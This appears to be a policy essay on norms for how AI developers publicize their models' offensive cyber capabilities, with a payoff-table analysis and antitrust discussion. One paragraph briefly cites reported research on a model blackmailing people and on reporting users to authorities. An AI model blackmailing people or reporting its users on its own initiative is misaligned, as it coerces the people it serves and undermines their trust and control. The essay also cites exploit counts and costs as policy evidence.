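The law lets developers advertise an accurate hacking score, so for now a stricter limit would have to come from the developers themselves, or from the people who test and buy their models. Developers have made several voluntary promises about testing for dangerous skills, but there seems to be no established norm on how they may use the results in marketing.

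### What developers and researchers have proposed

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. The reports would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. The promise did not address whether they could advertise the results. It was also vague enough that companies could keep it with little effort. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta, another signatory, publicly described its weapons tests in a single sentence.

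The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, offers more detailed guidance. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers the thresholds, tests and safeguards in developers' safety policies, and a separate technical report from the Forum covers the tests themselves. Both reports are about managing danger rather than publicity.

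The closest thing to a norm for publicizing dangerous capabilities covers biology. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Forum proposed tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests, because models' biological skills were advancing so quickly. A similar scheme for hacking could publish which threshold a model had reached and share the exploit results only with governments and vetted defenders.

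The Forum's members also agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to *FMF Information Sharing*. A developer can use this agreement to send its competitors a warning without advertising anything, but hospitals and volunteer programmers wouldn't receive it.

The calls for restraint in 2026 mostly did not address how developers advertise dangerous capabilities. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that the world needed international standards for assessing AI capabilities, and that companies shouldn't take excessive risks to stay ahead of competitors, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Standard tests would make scores easier to trust, but they would also make it easier to advertise a lead. The same month, the heads of leading AI companies promised at the White House to "self-police" AI development,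 according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. News reports of the accord mention internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no rule on capability claims. The open letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists asked for tools to pace AI development, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

### Five possible rules

The hypothetical rules below run from strictest to mildest. None is a published proposal, although the last follows CSIS's advice that evaluators disclose the limits of their results. The table shows how each rule would apply to three announcements from 2026: Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's claim of a "state-of-the-art" result for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Cyber.

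OpenAI published the most figures with its November launch. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to have built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. OpenAI rated the model Critical. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that concerns about misuse led OpenAI to limit initial access to a small number of approved customers.

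| Rule | Anthropic, April | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't train for attack skills beyond general progress | Removes nothing, if Anthropic's account of the training is right | Removes some of the model's extra skill but not its lower refusal rate | Removes the product in its current form |
| Train and measure, but don't advertise | Leaves a general warning without examples or scores | Removes the three benchmark scores | Removes the exploit counts and scores |
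| Advertise defensive results only | Keeps the three repaired flaws, removes the exploits | Keeps the counts of fixes, removes the exploit score | Keeps the Firefox flaws and patches, removes the 948 exploits |
| Don't compare with rivals on attack tests | Removes almost nothing | Removes "state-of-the-art" | Removes almost nothing |
| State conditions, limits and safeguards beside each claim | Adds how many flaws experts had checked | Adds what CyberGym leaves out | Adds the test version and how many flaws were fixed |

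### Limiting the training

A ban on special training for hacking would not have prevented the year's most alarming announcement, that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train the model to hack, and outsiders can't easily check. The ban would instead have affected OpenAI, which was open about its training. Its launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, described the model as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities".

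Deciding which training to ban would also be hard. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the model, reports that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer that trains a model only to patch flaws will probably also make it somewhat better at exploiting them.

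The November results give a rough idea of what defenders would lose. On a new test of breaking into websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses and GPT-6 Astra, the general model, found 32%. The specialist model found about a quarter more, a difference a website's owner would notice. OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra agreed to help, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). But the rule wouldn't have kept OpenAI below Critical, its own highest danger level, because Astra had already reached that level without being a specialist security model.

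### Measuring without advertising

Under a ban on advertising, Anthropic could have published its system card in April and told the public to patch faster, but it would have had to leave the 27-year-old flaw and the other examples out of its announcement. The technical post is a harder case because Carlini and colleagues wrote it for researchers and practitioners and included advice for defenders, but also called the model a "watershed moment for security". The norm could allow results in a technical report but not on a product page, in a launch post or in an interview.

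The public would have lost a vivid warning that helped bring the heads of the big banks to an emergency meeting. Defenders would also have found it harder to learn what was available to them. Anthropic used the April announcement to invite open-source maintainers to apply for access, and OpenAI used its August post to tell customers tired of refusals about a model that refused less. A developer could announce such programmes without giving exploit scores, but few people may notice an announcement without evidence.

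Leaving out the June scores would have been a smaller loss. OpenAI advised most defenders to start with ordinary GPT-5.5, so the scores described a model that most readers of the post didn't need and couldn't get.

### Advertising only what the model has fixed

OpenAI has already shown what purely defensive advertising could look like. By November it had reported on its Daybreak page that Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, had identified 1,885 issues in 65 programs and produced 661 patches, 458 of which the programs' maintainers had accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, which may understate the project's success because one patch can fix several issues and maintainers may still be reviewing other patches. Even so, a buyer learns more from these numbers than from a score on known flaws.

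Defensive figures can still mislead. In June OpenAI displayed more than 500,000 "fixed findings" for Codex Security, its tool for scanning code. An automatic check produced that number, while human reviewers had marked only a little over 70,000 findings as fixed. The rule would push developers to compete on counts like these, and a company can raise its count by scanning more code or reporting trivial flaws.

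In April, this rule would have removed the most important part of the warning. Mythos Preview had improved most clearly at building exploits, and Cheng and colleagues called this a main reason for restricting the model. Anthropic would have had to restrict it without fully explaining why. It also could not have revealed that engineers with no formal security training had asked for an attack in the evening and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. Defenders need to know that attackers may soon need much less skill, although attackers can learn this from the same story.

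The rule would also hide less from attackers than it seems to, because anyone who reads that a model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox can guess that the model would be useful for breaking into Firefox.

### No comparison with rivals

OpenAI's June post shows how this rule could fail if it were worded too narrowly. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5-Cyber only with its own GPT-5.5, but claimed the highest CyberGym score it had measured from a single model. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) quotes Altman repeating the "state of the art" claim on social media. Readers would take either statement to mean that the model had beaten Anthropic's, so the rule would have to cover phrases like "state of the art" as well as competitors' names. Even then, Neowin could have compared the two companies' scores itself.

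The other two announcements would hardly have changed. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's CyberGym result only with Claude Opus 4.6. It did claim the highest scores of any model, but on general programming tests. The comparisons in the November press reports were with OpenAI's own earlier models.

Under this rule, however, defenders would have lost only the news of a narrow lead, which was little help in choosing which model to buy. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber preview's usefulness for finding bugs, proposing patches and running tests "matters more than benchmark gains", according to the Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026). Buyers who still wanted a ranking could get a more reliable one from an independent tester.

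### Stating the conditions beside the claim

The mildest rule would not have removed anything from the three announcements, but it would have changed how they read. In April, Anthropic's main announcement said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, but in the technical post, Carlini and colleagues explained they couldn't be certain of this. Outside experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic assumed the rest would be similar, although it was sending the most serious reports for review first, so the sample may not be typical.

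The announcement also featured the old FFmpeg flaw but left out Anthropic's judgement, given in the technical post, that the flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The announcement could have included this judgement in one extra sentence.

In June OpenAI cautioned that benchmarks are "only one part of the story". That is true of every benchmark, so readers learned nothing about CyberGym from it. It would have been more useful to say that CyberGym tests neither finding flaws nor patching them. OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said had not produced a complete browser attack by itself "under the conditions tested". Irregular stated the limits of its Astra results just as clearly.

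The November figures needed the most explanation:

- OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is lower than the score it had reported for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. To make sense of this, a customer would need to know that the company had since moved to a new internal version of the test.
- GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with the Daybreak Blue access tier refused them all. The gap is therefore about willingness, not skill.
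- 588 of the 948 exploited Linux flaws were previously unknown, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. The other 360 were not.
- CyberScoop reported that the developers of the affected software had patched all the flaws, according to The Vanguard USA. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that work on other fixes was still under way. A Linux user would like to know which is right.

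Disclosing detailed conditions can also help attackers. The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. Defenders or a criminal group could use that figure to plan a similar search. A sensible rule would require developers to disclose the facts that limit a claim, such as missing defences or the number of attempts, but let them withhold their methods and costs.

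A developer that admits more than its rivals may suffer for it. One contributor to *On closed door safety research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that the press had punished Anthropic for being the only company to publish research on its model blackmailing people. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present a related behaviour, reporting users to the authorities, as a desired feature. The reply weakens the example, but a buyer could easily think less of a product because its maker lists more limitations. A common rule would remove that disadvantage if every developer followed it.

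### Would competitors keep to a rule?

A company benefits most from advertising when its rival can't or won't do the same. In June, OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber while export controls kept Anthropic's two newest models offline. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the race to supply defenders was heating up even while Anthropic remained in limbo. A voluntary rule would give each company a similar opportunity whenever the other kept quiet.

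Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to leave exploit scores out of their advertising. The table gives invented figures for each company's profit from a launch, in millions of dollars, with A's profit listed first.

| | B keeps the rule | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 100, 100 | 50, 120 |
| A advertises | 120, 50 | 80, 80 |

A makes $20 million more by breaking the rule if B keeps it, and $30 million more if B breaks it too. So A advertises no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each makes $80 million, although each would have made $100 million if both had kept quiet.

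Repeated launches can change this. If B responds to a breach by advertising at every later launch, A gains $20 million once and then loses $20 million each time. Breaking the rule stops being profitable once A expects more than one later launch. OpenAI released five models or previews with "Cyber" in their names between April and November 2026, so a rival would have plenty of chances to respond. Advertisements are also public, so B would notice a clear breach within hours.

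Unclear breaches are a bigger problem. OpenAI could have argued in June that "state of the art" named no competitor, and Anthropic could have disagreed. If each company thinks the other broke the rule first, the arrangement will collapse even though neither meant to cheat. A company about to sell shares may also care more about this month's headlines than about later launches.

### Who could make it worth keeping?

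A penalty works if it is larger than the gain from advertising. In the example, a penalty of $25 million is enough to keep A quiet as long as B is quiet, but if B advertises, A will still advertise too. A penalty above $30 million makes staying quiet the better choice in both cases.

Buyers could reduce what developers gain from advertising dangerous capabilities. If security teams asked how many real flaws a model finds and how many of its patches work, developers would win fewer sales with exploit scores. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are well placed to ask, because they were launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and joined OpenAI's partner programme in June. But they sell protection against attacks, so frightening scores can help their sales too.

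Testing bodies could set terms for the use of their results. AISI, for example, could require any company that quotes a score from The Last Ones to name AISI, give the number of attempts and state that nobody was defending the network. OpenAI's August sales page would have failed two of those three requirements. Irregular already asks anyone citing its Astra assessment to credit it and link to the page, and the link at least leads readers to the assessment's limits. Outside AI, the German consumer testing organisation Stiftung Warentest charges companies for a licence to advertise with its ratings and sets conditions on how they present them. But developers can respond to such terms by going back to advertising their own tests, or by giving a strict tester less access next time.

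*Auditors* matter most for checks that require access to a company's records, such as whether it trained a model specially for hacking or really ran a test as described. Even an auditor won't catch every breach. If the penalty for a breach is $40 million but the auditor detects only half of them, the expected penalty is $20 million, which equals the gain from a breach when B is quiet and is less than the gain when B is advertising.

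*Governments* could write the rule into their contracts. OpenAI said in June that within a month it had set up partnerships on access to its security models with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. If breaking the rule cost a developer $40 million in such contracts, and breaches were easy to see, keeping the rule would be the more profitable choice in both columns of the table. But a ministry that wants the best available tool may not carry out a threat to withhold a contract. The threat would be more believable if the contract only required the supplier to state its test conditions, since the supplier could do that without losing much.

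Some expert opinion supports giving governments and testers a role. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 rated competition between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. They assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are opinions about competition in general, so they don't show that advertising is a large part of the problem.

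### Antitrust limits

Competitors who agree to withhold information may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions don't excuse one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1986 it upheld an FTC order against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers checking whether treatment was necessary. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly refused to give exploit scores to security teams that wanted them, they would be in a similar position.

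Courts have been more lenient about rules meant to stop misleading advertisements. The California Dental Association restricted its members' claims about discounts and quality, and in 1999 the Supreme Court refused to condemn the restrictions without a full study of their effects. The Court thought the restrictions might help patients, who find it hard to check dentists' claims. Buyers of AI models have the same difficulty with developers' claims.

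An agreement to state test conditions would probably be the safest of the five, because buyers would get more information. An agreement not to compare models is riskier, since the FTC has encouraged truthful comparisons with named competitors since 1979. An agreement not to train for hacking would probably be the riskiest, because it limits the product itself. European law also restricts such agreements, but can exempt one that benefits consumers enough and doesn't go further than necessary.

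Developers can avoid much of this risk by not making an agreement. Each may adopt a rule on its own and publish it, and competitors may generally lobby together for a law. A government or an independent tester can also set terms for everyone. But if the developers privately wrote the tester's terms together, a court could still treat those terms as an agreement among them. The Forum's arrangement for sharing information about capabilities needs similar care, because a warning about a dangerous skill could easily reveal what a competitor plans to launch and when.

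### Developers outside the agreement

Some developers will never adopt such a norm. The Chinese company 360 promoted its tools as an answer to Mythos, and the makers of freely downloadable models can't control who uses them. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. A strict rule on publicity could make that disadvantage slightly worse if it kept approved defenders from finding out which commercial model would help them most.

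An outsider's boasts matter most if the outsider sells to the same customers. In the payoff table, a third company that advertised to them would have much the same effect as B breaking the rule, so A would be more tempted to advertise too. 360 is unlikely to win many contracts from American security teams, but some of those teams could choose a cheap downloadable model with a high exploit score, because they can run it without applying for access.

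The members could let themselves advertise in response when an outsider does, much as OpenAI's safety framework makes an exception for when competitors release dangerous models without safeguards. But some outsider will nearly always be advertising, so a broad exception would end a ban on exploit scores almost immediately. A rule about stating test conditions doesn't need the exception, because a developer can respond to a competitor's score by publishing its own and still explain how it tested the model.
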